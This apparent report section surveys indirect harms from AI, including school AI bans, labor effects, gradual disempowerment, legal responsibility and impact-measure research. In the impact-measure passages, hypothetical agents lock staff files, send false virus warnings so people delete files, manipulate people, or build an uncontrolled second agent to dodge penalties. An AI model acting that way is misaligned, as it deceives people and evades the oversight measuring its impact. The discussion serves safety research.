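An owner had to decide whether to close a website before knowing if attackers would break in. Suppose closing a shop's website for six hours costs $60,000 and a break-in would cost $3 million. Closing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than two percentage points. In the hours after the leak, no fix was available and attackers were already trying, so it was reasonable to guess that closing a website with valuable data would meet that threshold. The guess was much less reasonable for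 a website that held nothing private and could easily be restored.

The best evidence of overreaction would come from a comparison with websites that stayed online and unpatched. Few of them seem to have been harmed so far, but a careful intruder might stay hidden for months. Trail of Bits, another security company, also said it had an unpublished attack that worked on ordinary servers, so the danger was real even if criminals hadn't yet managed to attack widely.

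The flaws were already in the software when the AI found them in October. Without the AI, somebody would probably have found them later, and that person might have been a criminal who told nobody. The total effect of the discovery therefore includes both the shutdowns it caused and any worse attack it prevented.

### Banning AI in schools

School districts have also acted before the evidence was conclusive. *Education Week* reported in September 2026 that the two largest U.S. districts had announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

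Few studies could have guided either decision. *Education Week* reported in November that a Stanford review had found 1,686 papers on AI in education, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

A 2025 experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues shows that AI's effect on learning depends on how students use it. Nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practiced mathematics with different kinds of help. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints written by teachers instead of answers did 127% better in practice, and about as well on the exam as those who had practiced without AI.

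The ordinary chatbot helped students do exercises, and many responded by relying on it instead of thinking for themselves. Banning chatbots in class prevents this there, but it also stops teachers from offering the version that gives hints. Students can still use an ordinary chatbot at home without guidance. A ban could therefore end the safer use while the more harmful one continues, although younger children may have less access at home.

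A temporary ban is easy to reverse, and a district could learn from how it lifts one. Los Angeles, for example, could let a randomly chosen half of its schools use AI a year before the others and compare what students learned in the two groups. Lifting the moratorium everywhere on the same day would allow only a before-and-after comparison.

### What employers do with the time AI saves

Experiments have found large gains from AI at work, while studies of whole labor markets have mostly found small effects. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports productivity gains of roughly 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments. In Denmark, the economic effects were smaller than 1%.

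Most of this gap may come from how little people use AI at work. *How Much Labour Displacement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which American workers used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3% of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and saved 1.4 to 2.2% of all hours. A worker who uses AI for 5% of her hours and saves about 20 minutes for each of them saves less than 2% of her working time. Also, over 70% of the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed tested simple, well-defined tasks, which make up only part of most jobs.

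The time saved is a direct effect, but the effect on jobs depends on how employers and customers respond. If a translation takes 20% less time and customers order 25% more translations because the price has fallen, translators work as many hours as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). If orders don't increase, the employer can cut a fifth of the hours or let everyone work at an easier pace.

Many studies compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI, and most have found no clear difference in employment. Meng and Chen asked how much job loss those results rule out. They assume that employment in an occupation changes as follows:

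Δlog *L* = −*q* × (share of work time done with AI)

Here *L* is employment and *q* measures how strongly employment falls as AI use rises. If employers turned all the time saved into job cuts, *q* would be about 0.36, because each hour of AI use saves about 0.36 hours. An occupation that did 10% of its work with AI would then lose about 3.5% of its jobs.

Meng and Chen repeated two earlier comparisons using a large monthly survey of American households. In the first, which follows a study by Yale's Budget Lab, the data were compatible with any *q* up to 0.39. In the second, the limit was 0.45, and complete conversion corresponded to 0.35. Neither comparison can rule out that every hour saved became a lost job, or that no jobs were lost. Newspaper readers who see "no effect on employment" could easily miss that the data are compatible with both.

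These limits depend on assumptions, most importantly that workers use AI in proportion to how exposed their jobs are. Meng and Chen also chose some of their methods after seeing the results. The comparison can be distorted in the same way as the French job-counseling trial. If a displaced copywriter takes a job in a shop, employment falls in the exposed occupation and rises in the comparison occupation, so the gap between them overstates the total loss.

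The signs of trouble are clearer for young workers, but researchers don't agree on the cause. One American study found a 19% gap for people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, and another found a 12.4% decline for a similar age group. Part of the 19% gap predates generative AI, and the gap shrinks when researchers account for education. Interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the 12.4% decline. Meng and Chen add that young workers in exposed jobs also lost ground around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. In Denmark, a decline among young workers wasn't concentrated in workplaces that encouraged AI use, so AI probably wasn't simply doing their work there. Employers may have hired fewer beginners because they expected AI to improve, or the decline may have had nothing to do with AI.

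If firms stop training people because of their expectations about AI, the damage could outlast those expectations. Suppose AI does the simple work that once paid for a trainee accountant, so that training one now costs a firm $50,000. A trained accountant is worth $200,000 to the firm that eventually employs her, which is equally likely to be any of ten local firms. The firm that trains her can therefore expect only $20,000 in return, so no firm trains anyone, even though the ten together would gain $150,000 from each trainee. When experienced accountants become scarce, training more will take years.

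### Two views of adaptation

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) say governments and companies should do more to adapt to AI. By adaptation they mean changes that reduce the harm from AI without altering what the AI can do or who has it. They argue that controlling AI itself will become harder as training gets cheaper, because more people will be able to build a given system. Users can also remove safeguards, and restrictions block good uses as well as bad ones. For example, a model that won't discuss viruses is less useful to both terrorists and medical students.

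Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation by where it interrupts the path to harm. For example, criminals may use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can *avoid* some attacks by making its employees' contact details harder to find. It can *defend* itself by training staff to recognize the emails and limiting who can open sensitive files. If the criminals still get in, it can *remedy* the harm, for example if it has already planted false documents among the real ones. In the terms of the triage example, Bernardi and colleagues hold the tool fixed and look for the human responses that lead to the fewest errors.

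Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) fear in *Gradual Disempowerment* that sensible adaptations could add up to a disaster. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do almost everything that people do, and more cheaply, each company has a reason to replace its workers, and companies that keep them will lose business to competitors. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

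Kulveit and colleagues believe that people could permanently lose their influence over society, perhaps while the economy was still growing, and that humanity might even die out. No AI system has to seek power or malfunction for this to happen. People might also find it hard to stop, because the losses of influence reinforce one another. For example, voters could try to protect jobs through politics, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend the money on lobbying against them.

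Bernardi and colleagues warn of a similar danger, and one of their examples is a society that hands more and more decisions to AI because each handover looks efficient. They add that AI may develop faster than institutions can respond, and that some damage could be permanent. They differ from Kulveit and colleagues mainly in expecting governments, companies and researchers to do the adapting, by noticing a harm, choosing a response and checking whether it worked. Kulveit and colleagues expect those same institutions to change as they come to depend less on people, so they may no longer want to correct the harm.

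### Evidence for each view

Recent events in computer security mostly support Bernardi and colleagues. Defenders fixed a record number of flaws, and website owners responded to the PHP leak within hours. The hint-giving tutor in Turkey also shows that changing how people use AI can remove a harm while keeping much of the benefit.

But the NCSC's finding that basic precautions would have stopped nearly every attack is also discouraging, because organizations had known about those precautions for years and many hadn't taken them. Adaptation worked best where the danger was obvious and the repair was quick. Lost skills and missing trainees are harder to notice and take much longer to replace. Bernardi and colleagues suggest human oversight of important decisions as one defense, but Mitchell and colleagues expect that oversight to weaken as people use AI more. Mitchell and colleagues propose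 rotating overseers and adding steps that make them think, which would be a further adaptation to the side effects of the first.

The small effects on employment so far are little evidence for or against Kulveit and colleagues' prediction, which concerns a time when AI can replace people in almost every role. AI now accounts for only around 5% of working hours. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption about AI's capabilities looks more plausible after the rapid advances of 2026, but the prediction also depends on how institutions respond.

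Some early steps in the argument have partial support. The Polish doctors may have lost skill, and young people may be getting fewer chances to learn. Kulveit and colleagues call the second of these "anticipatory disinvestment" and argue that it reinforces itself, because a shortage of skilled people makes employers rely on AI still more. But none of this evidence measures people's influence over governments or culture, and a fall in the number of trainee accountants is far from showing that a state will ignore its citizens. Workers' share of national income has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, and a lasting fall in that share would be a more direct warning.

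The school bans and website closures are evidence against the idea that institutions can't refuse a useful technology or give something up for safety. But they are an easy test, because a public school district doesn't lose its students to a rival that allows chatbots, and Wikipedia has no close competitor that could take its readers during an outage. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on competition, so a better test would come from an industry where some companies keep people in charge of important decisions and others don't. If the cautious companies kept their customers, or regulators made the others keep people in charge too, the pressure to hand over control would be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues expect.

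## Who answers for harm that passes through other people's choices

Knowing what caused a harm isn't enough to decide who should answer for it when the harm passed through other people's choices. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, each company replaces its workers because its competitors do, and each could truthfully say that the harm also depended on what others chose. The developer of a triage tool that nurses stopped checking could say the same, and so could the nurses, who neither wrote the software nor set the staffing.

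### Cause and responsibility

To judge causation, lawyers use a *but-for test*, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose the tool ranks a man with a heart attack as able to wait, the nurse doesn't check, and he dies. He would have lived if the tool had ranked him correctly, if the nurse had checked, if the hospital had kept a second nurse on the shift, or if a bus crash hadn't filled the department that evening. The wrong ranking, the missed check, the lack of a second nurse and the crash all pass the test, so it gives no reason to single out any of them.

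The test can also clear someone who is plainly at fault. If the hospital would otherwise have bought a rival's tool with the same flaw, the man would have died anyway, but few people would accept that as an excuse for knowingly selling a faulty tool.

Responsibility therefore also depends on factors such as whether someone could have foreseen the harm and prevented it at a reasonable cost. Whoever should pay for the harm may not be able to fix the problem. A developer that advertised its tool as needing no supervision might owe the man's family compensation, but only the hospital can get its nurses to start checking again.

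### The argument for direct harm only

A developer could argue that it should answer only for its system's direct effects, for three reasons:

1. Other people's free choices break the chain between the system and the harm.
2. Nobody can foresee how people will react.
3. Charging developers for people's reactions would reward them for controlling people.

The first reason has a long history in legal philosophy. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that when we trace a harm back to its cause, we usually stop at a free, deliberate and informed act. If a man burns down a barn, we trace the fire to him, not to the shop that sold him the matches.

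Most adaptive responses don't fit that description. A nurse who stops checking doesn't intend harm, may not know how often the tool is wrong, and has a full waiting room. The employers on Freelancer.com who stopped trusting cover letters chose freely, but none meant to hurt people who wrote their own. Hart and Honoré also accepted that someone who persuades another person to do harm, or carelessly gives them the opportunity, can share the responsibility.

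### How people judge those who influence others

The first reason also depends on responsibility being a fixed amount, so that the more the last person bears, the less is left for everyone before her. People don't seem to judge that way. Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (2026), in *Responsibility for influencing others*, ran three experiments at Stanford with 50 participants each. In two of them, five club members voted on a proposal, and participants rated from 0 to 10 how responsible each member of the majority was for the result. Some members could see another member's vote, or got advice from a mentor before voting. The third experiment replaced the voters with gears in a toy, some of which could turn others.

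| Experiment | Influencer | Influenced | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible votes | 8.34 if aware of being seen, 7.90 if not | 8.17 | 7.57 |
| Mentor's advice | 8.29 | 7.14 | 7.32 |
| Gears | 8.43 | 7.15 | 6.73 |

Each member had one vote, so the mentors' higher responsibility ratings must come from their influence. Their average rating rose from 7.86 when no mentee followed the advice to 8.47 when all did. Participants still held mentees almost as responsible as members who had decided alone.

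When Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu reanalyzed the data to allow for differences in how participants responded to each role, mentors were still rated higher than everyone else, but the small gap between mentees and independent voters was no longer reliable. In the experiment with visible votes, only the gap between influencers and independent voters remained reliable, so the evidence that awareness matters is weak.

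Every influencer in these experiments also voted, so the results don't show how people would judge someone who only influenced others, which is closer to a developer's position. A club vote is also very different from a patient's death, and most people's judgments may be unfair. But it is not simply common sense that a later choice clears everyone who acted earlier of blame.

### What a developer can foresee

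A developer can't predict which nurse will stop checking, or when, but it can expect that some will, just as an insurer expects some drivers to crash. Bainbridge's warning about lost practice and Spence's theory of signaling were both decades old when today's AI tools arrived. Freelancer.com couldn't have known how much less employers would rely on tailored letters, but it had good reason to expect some change.

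The Lucas critique strengthens the second reason, because nobody has past data on how people respond to the first system of its kind. But that excuse soon stops applying. Once a hospital's records show that nurses have almost stopped overriding the tool, the hospital and any developer that sees the records know about the problem. If developers answered only for reactions they had actually foreseen, they would have an incentive not to look for any. It would be fairer to hold them responsible for the reactions a careful developer would have foreseen.

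The second reason is sound for consequences that no one could foresee. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that lifting a finger can eventually change the weather, and with it who is born. They conclude that a measure of an AI agent's impact should count only what the agent could have predicted.

### Clinginess and scapegoating

Researchers have studied the third reason most closely in work on AI agents, which choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. To discourage needless damage, they subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

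total reward = task reward − β × (difference between the actual world and the baseline)

The *baseline* is the situation that the agent compares with the actual one, and β sets how much the difference matters.

In *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* (2018), Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher who blogs as TurnTrout, described a dilemma in penalizing an AI's impact. He imagined several ways a person could cause a forest fire: lighting it, persuading someone else to light it, accidentally inciting someone else to light it, or setting off a long chain of events that ends with someone lighting it. None of these fires would have happened without that person, so a penalty on all consequences treats them alike.

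If an agent is penalized for all effects, including people's reactions to it, it has a reason to stop people from reacting. Turner calls such an agent *clingy*. Exempting people's actions from the penalty gives the agent a reason to get them to do the damage for it, which he calls *scapegoating*.

Suppose an agent earns 15 points for reorganizing a company's shared folders and loses 1 point for each other file that changes as a result. The staff will respond by renaming 20 of their own files to match. If those changes count, the agent scores −5. It could keep all 15 points by locking the 20 files first so the staff couldn't rename them.

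Suppose the agent's task is to free up disk space, the quickest way is to delete 20 files people still need, and the penalty ignores anything people do. The agent would score −5 if it deleted the files itself, but 15 if it sent a false virus warning that led the staff to delete them.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, doubted that a full penalty would always make an agent clingy, because stopping people from acting is itself a large effect. If the lock also blocked 30 edits that the staff would have made anyway, the agent would lose 30 points and would do best to leave the folders alone. An agent benefits from clinginess only if it can block people's reactions to it without disturbing much else.

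### Removing only the agent's actions

Turner proposed comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent does nothing but people behave as though they had watched it carry out its plan. The obvious comparison would instead have people behave as they would have without the agent. Under Turner's proposal, the staff rename 20 files in both versions, so the agent isn't penalized for those changes and gains nothing by locking the files.

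In the triage table, this means comparing 110 errors with 160, because the nurses have stopped checking in both cases. By that measure the tool prevents 50 errors, although patients suffer 10 more than they did before the tool. A system that has made things worse can therefore score well if the comparison leaves out the effects of every reaction to it.

Some human acts are possible only because of what the agent did. If an agent pushes a vase to where a person can reach it and she breaks it, she could not have done so without the push, so the agent would still incur a penalty for her decision. Turner's solution was to make a separate comparison at each step and count only effects that actually happen in the end, so an agent that knocks a vase off a table and catches it incurs no penalty.

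Turner concluded that this version eliminates clinginess as long as the agent can't manipulate people. If it can, it could threaten someone into breaking the vase and incur no penalty. He saw no way to distinguish this from a person simply deciding to break a vase unless we first judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

Krakovna also objected that the method gives agents a reason to work through people, and that comparing one step at a time can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls off the end a minute later. Once the vase is on the belt, it will fall whatever the agent does next, so the fall is part of the baseline. Slow influence on people could escape the penalty in the same way. Turner replied that he had meant each comparison to extend into the future, so that the agent would be penalized once, when it put the vase on the belt.

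### Choosing a baseline

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested three baselines in simple computer games where an agent moves from square to square.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the world with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it, because eating it would change the world |
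| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | It saves a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | It ignores delayed effects unless it projects both worlds forward |

Krakovna and colleagues call taking the sushi *interference* and putting the vase back *offsetting*. They measured the difference between two worlds by *relative reachability*, which is how much harder it has become, on average, for the agent to bring about other situations:

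*d*(*s*; *s*′) = average over all situations *x* of max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the actual situation, *s*′ is the baseline, and *R*(*s*; *x*) is how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. Under this measure, breaking a hundred vases gets a larger penalty than breaking one, because it rules out more situations. When the measure was combined with the stepwise baseline and forward projection, the agent avoided both interference and offsetting in the tests.

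The diner in the sushi game eats whatever reaches the end of the belt and never responds to the agent. The tests therefore show that an agent can learn to leave people alone when they do what they would have done anyway, but not how it would treat people's reactions to it, which is where Turner's dilemma arises.

Doing nothing isn't always a harmless baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing would mean a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so an agent judged against that baseline isn't penalized for spilling it.

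### What later work has changed

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) changed the recommendation to a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start. In its example, an agent opens a door to go to a store, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. If the comparison is instead with a world where the agent never left, the broken vase keeps counting against it, so it has a reason to close the door.

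This baseline can also bring back offsetting, although *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that offsetting is sometimes desirable, as it is with the door. Naiff and Goel think that undoing a change soon afterward is often harmless, but that undoing it much later may hurt people who have since made decisions that depend on it. For example, a hospital that has trained its nurses around a triage tool for five years can't safely remove it overnight.

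Turner later developed *attainable utility preservation*, which penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a range of other goals. The penalty would probably apply as soon as an agent gained control over every employee's files, even before it used that control, so it discourages some forms of clinginess. But the penalty covers only the agent's own abilities. Naiff and Goel describe how an agent could escape it through a form of scapegoating, by building a second agent that it doesn't control.

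*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on Turner's measure with a method that adjusts the strength of the penalty as the agent works and guarantees a limit on how often the agent breaks a rule. Someone still has to decide whether a person's reaction counts as breaking the rule. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a world where the agent takes no action as a common baseline in the field, so it still matters what people are assumed to do in that world.

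### What the dilemma means for companies

The danger described in the third reason is real. If Freelancer.com had to pay for employers' growing distrust of cover letters, it would have a reason to hide how many of the letters AI had written. A developer that had to pay for every lapse by a nurse might insist on recording everything she did.

But if developers are excused for all reactions to their systems, a developer could shift the blame by adding an "approve" button so that a person always makes the final choice. Mitchell and colleagues found that people stop paying attention when they face repeated requests, so the button would not prevent many errors.

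Companies can also reduce harmful reactions without controlling anyone, as the Turkish chatbot did by giving hints instead of answers. Developers have more reason to look for such designs if they expect to be held responsible for people's reactions. A sensible rule would therefore hold developers responsible for reactions they could have foreseen and reduced without restricting people, and for any they brought about through deception or pressure. Someone would still have to judge which pressures are unacceptable, just as someone would have to tell Turner's agent which ones are.

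### Later choices in negligence law

Courts have long judged who answers for harm that passes through other people's choices. In American negligence law, another person's later act that contributes to the harm is an *intervening cause*. It relieves the first careless person of liability only if it is also a *superseding cause*, which usually means it was extraordinary or unforeseeable.

In 1970, a Los Angeles radio station sent a disc jockey around the area and offered cash to the first listener who found him. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road, and its driver died. The station hadn't told anyone to speed, but in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), California's Supreme Court upheld its liability because reckless driving was a foreseeable response to the contest.

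A party can be liable for harm even when another person causes it by committing a deliberate crime. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders in England escaped while their guards slept, then damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the government could be liable because the guards were there to stop the offenders from escaping.

A court would have trouble calling a tired nurse's reliance on a triage tool unforeseeable, because hospitals buy such tools for staff to rely on. The family of a patient harmed as a result would still have to prove that the developer was careless, for example by failing to warn about errors it knew of. Negligence law would also do little for a freelancer who lost work because employers stopped trusting cover letters, since courts rarely award damages for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, even when those losses are foreseeable.

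### Direct and indirect effects in environmental review

American environmental law has dealt with the same problem more explicitly. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Regulations issued in 1978 required agencies to consider both direct effects, which occur at the same time and place as the project, and indirect effects, which occur later or farther away but are still reasonably foreseeable. Indirect effects included changes in where people live and how they use land, such as the suburbs that grow along a new highway.

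Lawsuits widened these reviews, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025), but the Supreme Court also set limits. In 1983 it held that regulators didn't have to study the psychological harm caused by people's fear of a reactor restarting at Three Mile Island, where another reactor had partly melted down. The Court reasoned that the harm wasn't closely enough linked to a physical change in the environment. In 2004 it held that agencies don't have to analyze effects they have no authority to prevent.

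The Court went further on May 29, 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, which would make it easier to ship crude oil. An appeals court overturned the approval because the board hadn't properly studied the effects of more drilling in Utah and more refining on the Gulf Coast. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. Kranz and Perls (2025) explain in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* that an agency need not analyze the effects of projects that are separate in time or space, or outside its control.

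Three of the eight justices agreed with the result on narrower grounds. In their view, the board didn't have to study the oil's effects because it couldn't lawfully reject the railway over them. The government had also revoked the regulations that defined indirect effects, so the consulting firm ESA (2025) expects future reviews to focus almost entirely on direct effects.

More drilling was a clearly foreseeable response to a railway meant for oil. The Court still excused the board from studying such responses, which negligence law might have counted, because they came from separate projects that the board did not control.

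The decision gives AI developers less support than it seems to. It concerns what an agency must study and how far courts should defer to its judgment, not who pays for harm. Other regulators oversee oil wells and refineries, but often nobody outside a hospital monitors how carefully its nurses check an AI tool's output. A developer can also redesign its tool, while the board had no authority over drilling. California's fuel rules take the opposite approach to the decision by counting distant land clearing.

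### Proposed rules for AI developers

The SAFE AI Act contains the most ambitious AI liability proposal in the US Congress. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on November 19, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The discussion draft that followed would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

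Under such a rule, a developer whose AI agent broke into another company's systems during a test presumably couldn't escape liability by showing that nobody had told the agent to do it. But the rule covers what models do, not how people respond to them, such as when a nurse stops checking. It would therefore mainly strengthen liability for direct harm. Courts would have to settle cases in between, such as an agent that talks an employee into giving up a password.

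The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, might cover more reactions. In a defective-design claim, the injured person would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk, according to the text on congress.wiki. A patient's family could argue that the triage tool should have asked for the nurse's own judgment before showing its recommendation. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed another bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

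Illinois legislators have considered the opposite approach in *SB3444* (2026), which would shield developers of advanced models from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that was merely careless about people's reactions could then avoid paying for even a very serious harm.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, would keep the developer responsible for its AI model unless someone else "substantially and unforeseeably" altered it. Developers, distributors and the organizations that use a model could be jointly and severally liable, which generally lets an injured person collect full damages from any one of them. Each party's final share would depend on its contribution to the harm.

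The facts alone may not determine that share, as with the triage tool's ten extra errors. The court would then have to divide the cost on another basis, such as how careless the developer and the hospital had each been.

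## What AI impact assessments ask for and how they could report the two harms

A court would find it easier to divide damages for a patient's death between a developer and a hospital if both had written down beforehand what they expected the AI tool to do and how they expected nurses to react to it. An impact assessment is a natural place to record those expectations. The main laws and standards can cover both kinds of harm, but none requires an organization to report them separately.

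### Europe's fundamental-rights assessment

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, and the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official list includes systems for triaging emergency patients. The European Commission's *Article 27*, an online edition of one provision of the Act, sets out who must assess such a system's impact on people's fundamental rights before first using it. The duty falls on public bodies and on private organizations that provide public services, so it would cover a public hospital that buys a triage tool. The assessment has six parts:

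1. how the organization will use the system in its work
2. for how long and how often
3. which groups of people it is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to those people, given what the developer has disclosed
5. how people will oversee the system
6. what the organization will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

A hospital could mention nurses' fading vigilance under the fourth or fifth part, but nothing prompts it to. It could truthfully write that a nurse checks every recommendation, but that could be false six months later. The Act's separate article on human oversight comes closer to addressing this problem. It requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely on such systems too much. But nobody has to estimate how many nurses will stop checking or how that would affect patients.

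The hospital must update its assessment if it considers any part out of date. If nurses stopped checking, the assessment would certainly be out of date, but a hospital that doesn't measure checking may never find out. The hospital is also allowed to reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, including one by the developer. That is reasonable for the tool's ranking errors but riskier for nurses' habits, which can differ more from one hospital to another.

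None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the new start dates at December 2, 2027 for triage systems and the others on the same list, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

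Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A triage tool that a private hospital installs in early 2027 could therefore remain exempt even if the nurses' habits change completely, as long as the software's design stays much the same.

The amendment also lets organizations refer to their data protection assessments or copy parts of them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the impact assessment to data protection risks. A data protection assessment covers what happens to patients' records, and its writers have little reason to consider a nurse who no longer double-checks.

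The EU's AI Office must write a template questionnaire for these assessments. When the deadline was still August 2026, *Proposing PaFRIA*, a proposal for involving affected people in the assessments, noted that no template existed. The template would be the obvious place to ask how people are likely to respond to the system.

### Rules for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2, 2025, as ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Developers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risk". The Act defines this to include foreseeable harm to public health, safety, rights or society as a whole that can spread on a large scale, which is broad enough to include harm from people's responses to a model.

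Developers can comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter sets requirements that apply before a release or a major update. Developers must identify possible systemic risks, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they must take measures to reduce it and repeat the process.

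The code names four risks that every such developer must consider: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Estimating the harm from cyberattacks requires considering what criminals would do with the model, so the code does cover some adaptive responses, though mostly hostile ones. A gradual loss of skill among well-meaning users could count as a risk to society, but a developer could easily assess the four named risks without considering it.

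### Other public frameworks

ISO's guidance on impact assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, covers a system's intended and unintended uses, its foreseeable misuse, and the benefits and harms to everyone with a stake in it. The US standards agency NIST has a voluntary framework, first published in 2023, in which organizations describe impacts on individuals, groups and society. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire for federal departments that automate decisions. It produces a score from answers to questions such as how a system affects people's rights, health and income, and how easily those effects can be undone. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires US federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI before using it and to monitor it afterward.

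| Instrument | The system's own effects | People's responses |
|---|---|---|
| EU fundamental-rights assessment | Yes, as specific risks of harm | Only if the organization thinks of them |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Yes, largely through tests of the model | Mainly those of attackers |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Yes | Partly, through misuse and unintended uses |
| NIST framework | Yes | In general terms, within impacts on groups and society |
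| Canada's questionnaire | Yes, as effects of the decision | Not as a separate subject |
| US federal memorandum | Yes, including effects on rights | Indirectly, through monitoring |

Monitoring can detect harm that nobody predicted. But an agency that monitors only outcomes sees just the total effect, so it can't tell whether to repair the software or retrain its staff.

### Testing models on simulated people

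When a laboratory releases a new model, it usually publishes a "system card", which mostly reports tests of the model itself. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (October 2026), tries to assess more directly how models affect their users. It tested ten models on 809 kinds of behavior, such as whether a model guides a student's reasoning or does the student's work. For each behavior, a language model played a user in three situations, once as a teenager and once as an adult in each, which gave 48,540 conversations across the ten models. The simulated user pressed for the undesirable behavior, for example by stressing a deadline, and another language model judged the result.

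The models showed the helpful behaviors in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. They differed much more in avoiding harm (29.8% to 68.4%) than in being helpful (59.2% to 75.1%). In tests of *cognitive offloading*, which means letting the AI do one's thinking, they avoided the harmful behaviors only 22.9% of the time. In one conversation, a simulated student asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. When the student pressed, the model wrote the entire essay and called it "ready to paste in".

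The model writes the essay, but whether the student then learns less or hands over her next essay too depends on how she responds. A simulated student has no next essay, so the simulation can't show either outcome. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are only proxies for effects on people, and that such short conversations can't show growing dependence or fading skills. The failure rates also don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the simulated users were designed to make them fail.

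ImpactBench would presumably give a low score to a chatbot that hands out answers and a higher one to a chatbot that gives hints, and the students' exam results in the Turkish mathematics experiment would support that ranking. But nobody could have predicted from a benchmark score how far the students with the ordinary chatbot would fall behind.

Nineteen outside experts reviewed a sample of the conversations. Their majority verdict matched the AI judge's in 83.3% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They were less sure that the conversations tested the right thing, and called the examples adequate in 20 of 33 assessments. The project's website nevertheless presents the results as a "nutrition label" with letter grades. GPT-5.6 Luna got an F for promoting learning and skill development. A parent could easily take that grade to mean that children who use the model learn less,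 but nobody has measured whether they do.

### Layers and orders of effects

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed testing beyond the model, with three layers of evaluation called *capability*, *human interaction* and *systemic impact*. For misinformation, an evaluator would test how often a model makes false statements, whether people believe them, and whether the public loses trust in shared sources of information. The layers resemble the three groups into which Allmendinger and colleagues later sorted AI incidents. Weidinger and colleagues collected the evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found that most concerned capability.

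The layers show evaluators where to look, but like those groups, they don't separate direct effects from responses. For example, the harm to an apartment hunter who loses out to someone with an AI assistant could belong to the systemic layer even if landlords choose tenants exactly as before. An assessor who covered all three layers would have most of the evidence for both kinds of harm, but would still have to sort it into direct effects and responses.

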